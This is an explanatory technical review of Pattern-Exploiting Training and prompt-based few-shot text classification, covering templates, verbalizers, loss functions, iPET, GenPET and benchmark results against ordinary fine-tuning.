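# Pattern-Exploiting Training and natural-language prompts in few-shot learning

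## Pre-trained language models and the problem of few labelled examples

Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET) teaches a language model to classify texts from very few labelled examples. Schick and Schütze (2020) introduced it in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*. The method turns each input into a fill-in-the-blank question in ordinary language. For example, it adds "All in all, it was" and a gap to a restaurant review, and the model learns from as few as ten labelled reviews to fill the gap with "great" or "terrible". Later that year, in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze reported that a model with 223 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on a collection of hard language tests.

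Such results led to the broader claim that phrasing a task in natural language is critical to learning it from few examples. Testing that claim requires separating the phrasing from everything else that changes with it. This section begins with what a language model learns before it is given a task.

### Hidden words and next words

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words by training on a large body of text. This training needs no human labels, because the correct words are already in the text.

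A masked language model learns by filling gaps in text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network on books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) at random, replaced most of them with a special mask token, and trained the network to recover the originals. The network uses the words on both sides of the gap. In "the pizza was so ____ that we ordered another", the words after the gap are more useful for predicting the missing word than those before it. For each mask, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept the architecture and objective of the larger BERT model but trained for longer on more text. PET's first English results used their 355-million-parameter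 model.

GPT and its successors learn from left to right instead. Such a model predicts each word from the words before it, so the probability of a whole text is a product of next-word probabilities:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of web text "simply to predict the next word" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). A left-to-right model like this can write at length, which masked models do badly. However, its prompts must leave the answer for the end, whereas a mask can go anywhere in a sentence. Another type of model reads a whole input and then writes an output. The best-known example is T5, introduced by Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They estimate that BERT processed roughly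 137 billion tokens in pre-training and RoBERTa 2.2 trillion, so two models with the same architecture can differ greatly in how much text they have processed before being applied to a task.

### Fine-tuning with a new output layer

Before prompts, the standard way to turn such a model into a classifier was head-based fine-tuning, which replaces the layer that scores vocabulary words with a new layer that has one output per class. BERT puts a special classification token in front of every input, and the network's final vector for that token, $C$, has length $H$. The new layer is a $K \times H$ matrix $W$, with one row per class, and the class probabilities are $\text{softmax}(CW^T)$. Training on labelled examples adjusts $W$ and all the pre-trained weights together. For the larger BERT and a task with three classes, $W$ has 3,072 weights, compared with about 340 million pre-trained weights.

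Those 3,072 numbers start out random. Nothing in the second row initially connects it with "sports" or "contradiction", so the model must learn the connection from the labelled examples alone. The model sees masks throughout pre-training but not in this kind of fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch and tried to reduce it by leaving some of the words chosen for prediction unmasked. They also found that the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets. They therefore ran the training several times, with new random values in $W$ and a new order of examples each time, and kept the run that scored best on a development set, a set of labelled examples kept out of training and used to choose settings.

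How much the random start hurts performance depends on the task and the number of labels. Experiments on prompts repeatedly use the same few datasets. Five of the nine datasets test textual entailment, which is whether one text follows from another, or something similar.

| Dataset | What the model receives | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | A sentence from a film review | Positive, negative |
| Yelp | A restaurant review | One to five stars (a two-class version also exists) |
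| AG's News | The headline and body of a news story | World, sports, business, science and technology |
| MNLI | Two sentences, from many kinds of writing | Entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| SNLI | Two sentences, the first a photo caption | Entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| RTE | A passage and a short statement | Entailment, no entailment |
| CB | A short text and a clause that occurs in it | Entailment, neutral, contradiction |
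| BoolQ | A Wikipedia passage and a question from a Google user | Yes, no |
| WiC | Two sentences that share a word | Same sense, different sense |

RTE, CB, BoolQ and WiC belong to SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight tasks that reports the plain average of their scores. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues introduced it in *SuperGLUE* (2019) because models had overtaken the human estimate on its predecessor, GLUE, within little more than a year, scoring 88.4 against 87.1. The full training sets range from 392,000 examples for MNLI to 250 for CB, with 67,000 for SST-2, 9,427 for BoolQ, 6,000 for WiC and about 2,500 for RTE. CB's development set has 57 examples, so a single answer changes accuracy by almost two points.

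In this literature, few-shot learning usually means training on 10 to 100 labelled examples, and zero-shot learning means training on none. When Schick and Schütze gave RoBERTa a new output layer and trained it on ten examples, it did about as well as random guessing, scoring 21.1% on Yelp's five classes, 25.0% on the four of AG's News and 34.2% on the three of MNLI. With fifty examples it scored 82.1% on AG's News, and a thousand examples added less than five points. It improved far more slowly on MNLI, scoring 47.9% with a hundred examples and 73.1% with a thousand. The 73.1% excludes one of three runs, which failed to fit even its training data. PET scored 87.5% on AG's News with the same ten examples that gave the ordinary classifier 25.0%.

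### Telling the model what the task is

Schick and Schütze explain the failure with three short reviews. The first, "This was the best pizza I've ever had," and the second, "You can get better sushi for half the price," have different labels, and the label names reveal nothing about the task. The review to classify is "Pizza was average. Not worth the price." It belongs with the first if the labels depend on the dish, and with the second if they depend on whether the writer mentions money. The two labelled examples fit both rules, but a single sentence saying that the task is to identify whether the text mentions prices resolves the ambiguity.

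The argument is convincing for a human reader. Applying it to a language model requires the further assumption that the sentence describing the task narrows the model's options as it narrows a person's. The example also exaggerates the ambiguity, since ten or fifty reviews would rule out most of the interpretations that two leave open. It shows why a description could be as useful as many examples, but only experiments can establish whether it is, and how.

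The idea of putting a task into words came out of attempts to see what language models know without further training. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, worked on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles in which the solver must decide what a pronoun refers to. One puzzle reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". They wrote out the sentence twice, replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chose the version that a left-to-right model found more probable. A group of 14 models solved 63.7% of the 273 puzzles, compared with a previous best of 52.8% and 50% for random guessing. Scoring the whole sentence often gave the wrong answer because of the inserted noun itself, a problem similar to later trouble with label words. Scoring only the words after the noun worked better. The challenge did not last long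 as a test of machines, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) documents its end.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned facts from databases into sentences with a masked word, such as "Dante was born in [MASK]", and checked which word the model ranked first. On about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, the larger BERT model ranked the correct word first 32.3% of the time without fine-tuning. Always guessing the relation's most frequent answer would score 22%. When the sentence required the name Hamburg Airport is named after, BERT ranked three German surnames above Hamburg, which suggests that it was better at predicting the right kind of word than the right fact. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation by hand. Other wordings gave better results for some relations and worse for others, so they described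 their scores as a lower bound on the model's factual knowledge.

With GPT-2, prompting moved from querying facts to requesting tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued that web text contains countless tasks along with their solutions, and that a model good enough at predicting such text would have to learn some of them. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. On the usual measure of overlap with human summaries, GPT-2 averaged 21.40 with the hint and 15.03 without it. The hint clearly changed the model's output, but the summaries were still poor, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98.

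Radford and colleagues called all of this zero-shot because they did not change the model's weights. For translation, however, they placed pairs of English and French sentences in the input before the sentence to translate, and for factual questions they included sample questions and answers. Researchers later called this practice in-context learning and counted such pairs as examples.

*Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models* (Puri and Catanzaro, 2019) applied the approach to classification. The model received a multiple-choice question, such as "How is the text best described?", with the class names as options, and generated the answer. GPT-2 needed further training first, so Puri and Catanzaro trained it to pick a document's real title from a list of up to 15. Training it to predict which Reddit forum a document came from did not carry over to the classification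 tasks. With title training, the 355-million-parameter version scored between 65.5% and 68.3% on AG's News, depending on the amount of title data, and the smallest version scored 40.2%. Guessing gave 27.4%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the full training set gave 94.9%. Puri and Catanzaro describe the model as having no access to training data. It was not trained on the tasks' labels, but they used 2,000 held-back training examples per task as a validation set to compare class descriptions and model designs.

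T5 differs from the other models in this line because its task markers are barely natural language. For RTE, the input began "rte sentence1:", and the model had to produce the string "entailment" or "not_entailment". Raffel and colleagues treated the choice of marker as "essentially a hyperparameter", found that changing its exact wording had limited impact, and did not investigate further. Schick and Schütze judged such markers unsuitable for few-shot learning. The two positions are compatible because T5 was trained on the full datasets, where thousands of labelled pairs define the task regardless of the marker, whereas a task description can help most when labels are scarce.

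### Four premises

The claim that natural-language templates are critical to few-shot success bundles together four premises, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The fill-in-the-blank format beats a new output layer. The case for this needs no appeal to meaning in the template. A prompt keeps the layer that scores vocabulary words, in which "great" and "terrible" already have trained weights, so nothing has to start from random numbers. Puri and Catanzaro made the point about GPT-2: restrict its output to the possible answers, and the vocabulary becomes a ready-made classification layer. Min, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Processing via Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, pass on an estimate that a good prompt can be worth hundreds of labelled examples. Even if that is right, the format might earn all of it, with a template of no words at all.

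2. The wording of the template matters. The evidence from before PET points both ways. Petroni and colleagues saw results move with the phrasing when the model had no training on the task, and T5's developers saw little movement after a great deal of it. Few-shot training lies between those conditions.

3. The wording matters because the model understands it. Schick and Schütze write that their phrases "help language models understand a given task". There is a cheaper explanation for a hint like "TL;DR:", which is that summaries tend to follow it on the web. If understanding does the work, a template that describes the task should beat one that is irrelevant or misleading, and the margin should hold across many templates of each kind.

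4. The gain survives an honest count of the examples used. Labels can enter through the training set, through examples in the input, or through a development set that someone uses to pick the template and decide when to stop training. A method that trains on 32 examples and chooses its prompt with the help of 500 more has used 532, and its proper rival is an ordinary classifier with the same 532.

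## Turning a classification task into a fill-in-the-blank question

Testing the four premises about prompts separately requires an exact definition of a prompt. Schick and Schütze build a prompt from two functions. The template, which their papers call a pattern, takes an input and returns a text that contains exactly one mask. The verbalizer assigns each class one word from the model's vocabulary, called the label word. Each class must have a different label word so that the word that fills the mask identifies the class.

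For restaurant reviews on Yelp, Schick and Schütze wrote four templates. Two come before the review ("It was ___." and "Just ___!") and two come after it ("All in all, it was ___." and "In summary, the restaurant is ___."). All four use the same verbalizer, which maps one to five stars to "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". If a review exceeds the length limit of 256 tokens, the program shortens it before adding the template, so the blank is never cut off.

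Despite these examples, the definition does not require the template to describe the task. One of the templates for AG's News only places the blank in brackets between the headline and the body of the story, so the label words "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Tech" are the only hint of what belongs there. The definition also allows a null prompt, which consists of only the input and a mask, and a verbalizer that maps positive reviews to "dog".

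### From word scores to a loss

Let $P$ be the template, $v$ the verbalizer and $M(w \mid z)$ the model's raw score for the word $w$ at the mask in a text $z$. The score of a class $l$ for an input $x$ is the score of its label word:

$$s(l \mid x) = M(v(l) \mid P(x))$$

The softmax then runs only over the set of classes $L$, not over the whole vocabulary:

$$q(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(l \mid x)}}{\sum_{l' \in L} e^{s(l' \mid x)}}$$

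Choosing the class with the highest probability gives a zero-shot classifier without any training. Prompt-based fine-tuning uses labelled examples to adjust the model's weights, reducing the sum of the cross-entropy losses $-\ln q(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct class of example $x$.

The review "The crust was perfect" can be classified with the template "All in all, it was ___.", where "great" stands for positive and "terrible" for negative. If the model gives "great" a score of 4.0 and "terrible" a score of 1.5, the probability of the positive class is $e^{4.0} / (e^{4.0} + e^{1.5})$, which is about 54.6 / 59.1, or 0.92. If the review is labeled positive, the loss is $-\ln 0.92$, about 0.08, and training hardly changes the weights. If it were labeled negative, the loss would be about 2.58, and training would push the score of "terrible" up and that of "great" down about twelve times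 as strongly.

Prompt-based fine-tuning computes class scores in almost the same way as head-based fine-tuning. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) write the score of a class as the dot product of the label word's vector and the vector the network computes at the mask. An ordinary classifier also multiplies a class vector by an input vector, but its class vectors start out random rather than pretrained.

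Restricting the softmax to the label words ignores the scores of all other words. If "delicious" scored 6.0 in the example above, it would be the model's top choice for the blank, yet the probability of the positive class would still be 0.92 and the loss 0.08. Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*, object that this discards information the model could learn from. They compute the softmax over the whole vocabulary, then raise the probability of the correct label word and lower that of each wrong one. If the vocabulary contained only the two label words and "delicious", the probability of "great" would fall to 0.12 and the loss would rise to about 2.1.

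With a single template and 32 labelled examples, this change raised accuracy on RTE from 57.0% to 64.3%. On CB, accuracy stayed at 75.0%, while the F1 score, averaged equally over the three classes, fell from 72.8 to 62.8. The discarded scores therefore contain useful information, though not for every task.

### Two sentences and one blank

A task with two input sentences needs a template that relates them. For textual entailment, Schick and Schütze put a question mark after one sentence and the blank before the other. The pair "Mia likes pie" and "Mia hates pie" becomes:

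"Mia likes pie? ___, Mia hates pie."

The label words are "yes" for entailment, "no" for contradiction and "maybe" for neutral. "No" fits the blank here because the text then reads like a question and a reply. The first PET paper mistakenly swaps "Yes" and "No", both for this example and for MNLI. Schick and Schütze give the correct mapping in their follow-up, and Gao and colleagues use it too.

The formulas are the same for any number of classes. If "yes" scores 1.0, "no" 3.0 and "maybe" 0.5, the probability of contradiction is 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20 if contradiction is the correct label.

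The class names would make poor label words here. "Contradiction" is a linguistics term that rarely appears between two sentences in ordinary text, whereas "no" often does. A verbalizer therefore maps the researcher's categories to words that the model would have learned to predict in that position.

### Label words of several tokens

The original method works only if every label word is a single token. Many words are split into several tokens, because a model's vocabulary contains only frequent words whole. The follow-up paper extends PET to multi-token label words by putting one mask in the blank for each token. If "terrible" is split into "terri" and "ble", for example, the blank contains two masks.

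To score "terrible", which is split into the tokens "terri" and "ble", the model first computes the probability of each token at its own mask. The program fills in the more probable token and runs the model again to get the probability of the other. The score is the first token's original probability multiplied by the other token's new one. For example, if "ble" starts at 0.4 and "terri" at 0.1, the program fills in "ble" first. The probability of "terri" may then rise to 0.9, which gives a score of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

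This takes one run of the model per token, and training would have to repeat it for every possible answer to every example. In training, Schick and Schütze therefore always insert enough masks for the longest possible answer, read off all the probabilities in a single run and ignore any masks that an answer does not need. In the example, the score of "terrible" becomes 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. This approximation gives too low a score to tokens that depend on one another. If "great" had a probability of 0.2, it would score lower than "terrible" under the first method but higher under the second.

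These products do not sum to one over the possible answers, so cross-entropy is a poor training objective for them. The model could reduce it by making sequences such as "terri" and "fic" less likely, although no class uses them and the prediction would stay the same. Schick and Schütze use a hinge loss instead, which compares the correct answer $y$ only with the other permitted answers $y'$:

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \ln \tilde{q}(y \mid x) + \ln \tilde{q}(y' \mid x)\right)$$

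Here $\tilde{q}$ is the approximate score. The loss reaches zero once the correct answer is at least $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as each wrong answer. For a negative review with "terrible" at 0.04 and "great" at 0.2, the loss is about 2.6. Tam and colleagues avoid the problem by instead applying their whole-vocabulary loss to each token separately, so they never multiply probabilities.

Three SuperGLUE tasks need several masks, and in all three the label word is the answer itself. In COPA, the model chooses which of two statements is the cause or the effect of a third. In ReCoRD, it chooses which of several candidates fills a gap in a question about a passage, so the task is already a fill-in-the-blank question and its template adds no words. In WSC, SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, the number of masks could reveal the answer's length, so during training Schick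 and Schütze add as many as three extra masks, for which the model must predict an empty filler token.

Schick and Schütze trained ALBERT, a masked language model with 223 million parameters, on 32 examples per task and compared ways of filling the blanks. Full PET also distils the trained models into one, which the other trained versions do not. ReCoRD has only one template, so there was nothing to distil.

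| Version | COPA | WSC | ReCoRD (accuracy) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PET | 95.0 | 80.1 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| No distillation, most confident token first | 90.0 | 80.8 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| No distillation, left to right | 89.0 | 79.8 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| No distillation, all tokens in parallel | 77.0 | 80.8 | 82.5 | 80.2 |
| ALBERT without training | 72.5 | 59.9 | 84.7 | 72.5 |

Predicting all tokens in parallel hurts performance most on COPA, where the answers are whole statements. It doesn't hurt performance on WSC, where most predictions have one or two tokens. It is much less certain that predicting the most confident token first works better than going left to right. COPA and WSC have only 100 and 104 development examples, so a one-point gap on either represents a single question. The gap on ReCoRD, which has 10,000 examples, is better evidence, but it is only 1.3 points, the same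 small gain that training added on that task.

According to *Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET)*, Timo Schick's code repository for the method, evaluation time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the longest label, and a model that generates text may be the better choice when that label has about ten tokens or more.

### When the answer is a text

In December 2020, Schick and Schütze's *Few-Shot Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions* extended the idea to generating summaries and headlines. Their method, GenPET, has no verbalizer because the output is already natural language. It keeps the template with its single mask and uses PEGASUS, a 568-million-parameter model pre-trained to generate sentences removed from a document.

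The main design question was where to put the instruction. PEGASUS has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. When the input contained an instruction such as "Headline:", PEGASUS often ignored it and began an unrelated sentence. GenPET therefore places the instruction at the start of the output, and the model continues as if it had already written those words. For each task, Schick and Schütze combined two templates with two such openings, for example "E-Mail Subject:" and "E-Mail Topic:".

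PET can average class scores across prompts, but generated texts such as headlines can't be averaged this way. GenPET instead uses each of four instructions to generate one candidate for each of 1,000 unlabelled texts. It then scores every candidate under all four instructions and trains a final model on candidates drawn in proportion to their scores.

The hardest problem was that the model copied phrases from its training examples. After training on ten news summaries, one of which called Hugo Chávez "one of the most visible, vocal and controversial leaders in Latin America", it put "the most visible, vocal and controversial" into 92 of 1,000 new summaries, including one about the state pension. GenPET counters this by training one model on all four instructions together, and by scoring candidate summaries with a copy of PEGASUS that has not seen the ten examples and so assigns borrowed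 phrases a low probability.

The experiments covered six tasks and measured Rouge-1, the overlap of single words with a human-written text.

| Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mask added, no instruction | GenPET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.43 | 27.56 | 31.63 |
| 100 | 31.87 | 32.93 | 34.45 |

The middle column is relevant to the first premise because a bare mask in front of the input, with no instructions, accounts for about two fifths of GenPET's gain at both sizes. The other three fifths cannot all be attributed to the wording, since GenPET also used the unlabelled texts, combined multiple instructions and included safeguards against copying.

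### Markers, demonstrations and learned vectors

Several other things that researchers add to a model's input resemble templates, and some of the literature calls all of them prompts.

A demonstration is a labelled example in the input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, defines few-shot learning as giving the model such examples, typically 10 to 100, without changing its weights. Demonstrations usually need a template too. Gao and colleagues put each one through the same template as the text being classified and fill its blank with the correct label word, so a review to classify might come with "A joy from start to finish. It was great." Unlike a template, each demonstration uses up a labelled example.

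T5's markers identify the task but leave no blank to fill, and the model can write any answer. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, an answer such as "hamburger" on MNLI would count as wrong, though the trained models never gave one. PET cannot produce such an answer because it compares only the label words. The line between task markers and natural-language prompts is not sharp, since T5's marker for translation, "translate English to German:", is an ordinary instruction.

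A soft prompt consists of vectors instead of text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, define it as a prompt learned through training, and its vectors need not correspond to any words.

### Tasks that fit a blank badly

Gao and colleagues say their prompts suit tasks that fit a blank naturally, have short inputs and have few classes. The prompts did poorly on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The template added "This is ___." after the sentence, with "correct" and "incorrect" as label words. With 16 labelled examples per class and the larger RoBERTa, prompt-based fine-tuning scored 9.3 and head-based fine-tuning 33.9, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Searching for a better template and adding demonstrations raised the prompt-based score to 21.8.

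Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the inputs, since ungrammatical sentences are unlike the text the model was pre-trained on. The prompt's wording may also contribute. In ordinary text, "This is correct" after a sentence usually means that the sentence is true, so the label words could lead the model to judge truth instead of grammar. Both methods' scores varied widely between training samples, but the prompt's average was lower in every version.

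Prompts fail in a different way on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The question is easy to phrase, and one of PET's templates asks it directly, ending with a blank for "yes" or "no". Another imitates a dictionary entry, with the first sentence as example (a) of sense (1), so that "b" in the blank means the same sense and "2" means a new one. With 32 examples, PET scored 50.7% on the test set, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, although its developers had tried several phrasings.

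The suggestion that left-to-right models are bad at comparing two passages cannot entirely explain GPT-3's result, because ALBERT reads in both directions and did no better. Changing the loss helped a little, as Tam and colleagues reached 53.5%, and so did using a larger model. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a left-to-right model with 530 billion parameters scored 58.46% with examples in its input, compared with 77.9% for a supervised model. The supervised score shows that WiC can be learned, but a question that any reader would understand was not enough to get these models to do the task well.

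The number of classes matters less than whether each class has an obvious word to stand for it. Yahoo Questions has ten topics, such as "Health", "Sports" and "Politics", and PET scored 63.8% on it with ten labelled examples, against 10.1% for an ordinary classifier. TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, has only six classes, but some are awkward to name. Gao and colleagues used "Expression" for questions about abbreviations, and their handwritten prompt scored 84.8%, below the 88.8% of fine-tuning with a classification head.

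A class can have several label words whose scores are averaged, but Gao and colleagues found no significant gain from using more than one. Schick and Schütze tried to find label words automatically by searching for words to which the model gives a high probability for one class and a low probability for the others. With 50 examples, the search found poor words for three of Yahoo's ten topics and for all three MNLI classes. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 63.9% with handwritten label words to 52.6%, which was still higher than an ordinary classifier's 45.6%.

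Fill-in-the-blank questions can also produce ratings on a continuous scale. Gao and colleagues put one label word at each end of the scale and calculate the rating from the two words' probabilities. With "terrible" at 0 and "great" at 1, the pizza review above would get 0.92. On STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are, this method reached a correlation with human ratings of 71.0 out of 100, compared with 53.5 for head-based fine-tuning. T5 instead treats the task as classification, with the ratings rounded to the nearest 0.2 to give 21 classes.

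Structured prediction, in which the output has many connected parts, is harder. Marking every personal name in a paragraph, for example, requires a decision about each word, and one blank cannot hold all those decisions. Gao and colleagues consider this limit more fundamental than the other two, which models that accept longer inputs might ease, and leave it as an open question.

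## How Pattern-Exploiting Training works and what it achieved

A template, a verbalizer and a few labelled examples are enough to train a classifier, but someone still has to choose the template. A task usually has several plausible templates, and some work much better than others. Finding out which ones requires a development set, which a person with ten labelled examples does not have. Pattern-Exploiting Training avoids the choice by training models on all the prompts. It then uses their combined predictions to label a large amount of unlabelled text, and trains an ordinary classifier on those labels.

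### From several prompts to one classifier

PET begins by fine-tuning a separate copy of the language model for each prompt, using the cross-entropy loss over the label words. Schick and Schütze repeat this three times per prompt with different random seeds, because results vary a lot between runs. The four Yelp prompts therefore produce twelve models.

Training on ten examples can also damage a model by overwriting what it learned in pre-training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. As a guard, PET goes on training the model to predict hidden words. It takes unlabelled texts from the task, puts them into the template, hides 15% of their words and trains the model to recover them. The blank itself stays out of this exercise. The total loss combines the two objectives:

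$$L = (1 - \alpha) \cdot L_{CE} + \alpha \cdot L_{MLM}, \qquad \alpha = 0.0001$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the classification loss and $L_{MLM}$ is the word-prediction loss. The weight is small because the word-prediction loss starts out several orders of magnitude larger. Schick and Schütze picked it from three candidates on Yelp with 100 labelled examples and kept it for every other task. Training runs for 1,000 steps, each using four labelled examples and twelve unlabelled texts, so with ten labelled examples, each one appears 400 times.

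Next, the trained models label the unlabelled texts. Schick and Schütze used 10,000 texts per class, which they took from the original training set and stripped of their labels. The group's score for a class $l$ is a weighted average over the set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$:

$$s(l \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} w(p) \cdot s_p(l \mid x)$$

The weight $w(p)$ is either 1 for every prompt or the prompt's accuracy on the labelled examples before any training, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights. A softmax with a temperature of 2 then divides the averaged scores by 2 and turns them into probabilities. For the pizza review, with scores of 4.0 for "great" and 1.5 for "terrible", the division lowers the probability of the positive class from 0.92 to 0.78.

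Suppose a second prompt gets the same review wrong, with scores of 1.0 for "great" and 2.0 for "terrible", and the two prompts have weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The weighted average scores are 3.0 for "great" and 1.67 for "terrible", and the softened probability of the positive class is 0.66. The review goes into the new training set with a soft label of 0.66 positive and 0.34 negative, so the final classifier learns partly from the disagreement between the prompts.

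The final classifier is a fresh copy of the language model with a new output layer, the same design that did no better than guessing when trained on ten examples. It works in PET because it learns from tens of thousands of labelled texts, even if the labels are soft and sometimes wrong. PET uses prompts to turn a handful of labels into this large training set, and the model that a user ends up running contains no prompt.

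The drawback is computing time. On a single graphics card with 11 GB of memory, each prompt-based model took about an hour to train and another 15 to 30 minutes to label the texts, and the final classifier took two hours. For Yelp, the total is 17 to 20 hours.

### Iterative training

In plain PET, the models never learn from each other, so a poor prompt introduces mistakes into the soft labels. Schick and Schütze therefore developed iPET, an iterative version that trains several generations of models on growing training sets before the final step.

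iPET first trains a generation of models on the labelled examples, as before. For each model, it then picks a random quarter of the other models (with twelve models, about three of the other eleven) to label the unlabelled texts. From these texts, it draws new training examples for each class, favouring those that the labelling models scored highest, and adds them to the original labelled examples. Using a small group gives each model a different training set, while having more than one model in the group keeps any single model from having too much influence.

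Each generation trains on five times as many examples as the one before, and the process stops once every model has trained on at least 1,000. With ten labelled examples to start, the training sets contain 10, 50, 250 and 1,250 examples. In the last set, people labelled ten examples and models labelled the other 1,240. Each model-assigned label in these sets names a single class, whereas the final step uses soft labels.

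iPET can also start with no labelled examples. The untrained models then label the texts, and iPET selects ten for the first training set, divided equally among the classes. An untrained model may hardly ever choose some class, however, so there may be nothing to select for it. iPET gets around this by taking the 100 texts with the highest score for that class and sampling from them, even when another class scored higher. Without labelled examples there is also no accuracy to use as a weight, so the instructions in the timoschick code repository call for a plain average of the models' scores. After that, the training sets grow as usual.

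With this zero-shot start, accuracy rose with every generation on all four English datasets. To save time on AG's News and Yahoo Questions, Schick and Schütze also tried letting the first trained generation label the data for the fourth directly, but the results were clearly worse. They suspect that models trained on ten examples mislabel many texts when they have to label a lot of them, and that later models then learn those mistakes. With gradual growth, a weak generation only has to supply the few dozen labels it is most confident about.

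### The results of 2020

The main experiments used the larger RoBERTa model. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Labelled examples | Method | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo Questions | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Untrained, average prompt | 33.8 | 69.5 | 44.0 | 39.1 |
| 0 | Untrained, best prompt | 40.8 | 79.4 | 56.4 | 43.8 |
| 0 | iPET | 56.7 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| 10 | Head-based fine-tuning | 21.1 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
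| 10 | PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| 10 | iPET | 57.6 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 43.2 |
| 50 | Head-based fine-tuning | 44.8 | 82.1 | 52.5 | 45.6 |
| 50 | PET | 60.0 | 86.3 | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| 50 | iPET | 60.7 | 88.4 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| 100 | Head-based fine-tuning | 53.0 | 86.0 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| 100 | PET | 61.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| 100 | iPET | 62.9 | 89.6 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| 1,000 | Head-based fine-tuning | 63.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
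| 1,000 | PET | 64.8 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 85.3 |

As the number of labelled examples grows, PET keeps its advantage over an ordinary classifier longer on some tasks than on others. On AG's News, the advantage is very large at ten examples, about four points at fifty and zero at a thousand. On MNLI, PET barely beats guessing at ten examples, but it leads by 27 points at a hundred and still by 12 at a thousand. PET does slightly better on MNLI with 100 labelled sentence pairs than the ordinary classifier does with 1,000.

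Zero-shot iPET scored 87.5% on AG's News, more than the ordinary classifier reached with a thousand labelled examples. It had no labels to train on, but it used 40,000 unlabelled news stories. Schick and Schütze had drawn these in equal numbers from each class, a balance that real unlabelled text would not have.

The MNLI results in the table look odd, because iPET scored 53.6% without any labelled examples but 43.2% with ten. Even the best untrained prompt, at 43.8%, scored slightly higher than PET with ten examples. Schick and Schütze do not explain this. Perhaps the texts that untrained models score highest are clearer initial training examples than ten arbitrary sentence pairs. The ten examples might also have been unusually unhelpful, because each training set consisted of the first few examples of each class in the original data. The three runs differed only in their random seeds, so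 the small standard deviations (0.1 points for PET on Yelp, for example) do not show how much the results depend on the choice of labelled examples.

The choice of training settings seems a less serious worry. On Yelp with 100 examples, Schick and Schütze tried 15 combinations of learning rate and number of training steps, and PET outperformed the ordinary classifier under all of them. The settings they had used for the classifier were the best for it, while PET would have done better with fewer steps.

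Ordinary fine-tuning does not use unlabelled text, which puts it at a disadvantage against methods that do, so Schick and Schütze also compared Pattern-Exploiting Training with two methods that use it, UDA and MixText. Both create extra training examples by translating texts into another language and back, which requires a translation system that itself takes a great deal of data to train. The comparison used the smaller RoBERTa because MixText was built for a 12-layer network.

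| Labelled examples | Method | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo Questions | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | UDA | 27.3 | 72.6 | 36.7 | 34.7 |
| 10 | MixText | 20.4 | 81.1 | 20.6 | 32.9 |
| 10 | PET | 48.8 | 84.1 | 59.0 | 39.5 |
| 10 | iPET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 67.0 | 42.1 |
| 50 | UDA | 46.6 | 83.0 | 60.2 | 40.8 |
| 50 | MixText | 31.3 | 84.8 | 61.5 | 34.8 |
| 50 | PET | 55.3 | 86.4 | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| 50 | iPET | 56.7 | 87.3 | 66.4 | 56.3 |

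Schick and Schütze chose the number of training steps for the competing methods on the test set and reported the best result, which gave those methods an unfair advantage. PET still outperformed them in every comparison. With fifty examples, its lead had shrunk to less than two points on the two topic-classification tasks but was more than 14 on MNLI, an entailment task. On entailment, the prompts added something that the other methods did not get from unlabelled text.

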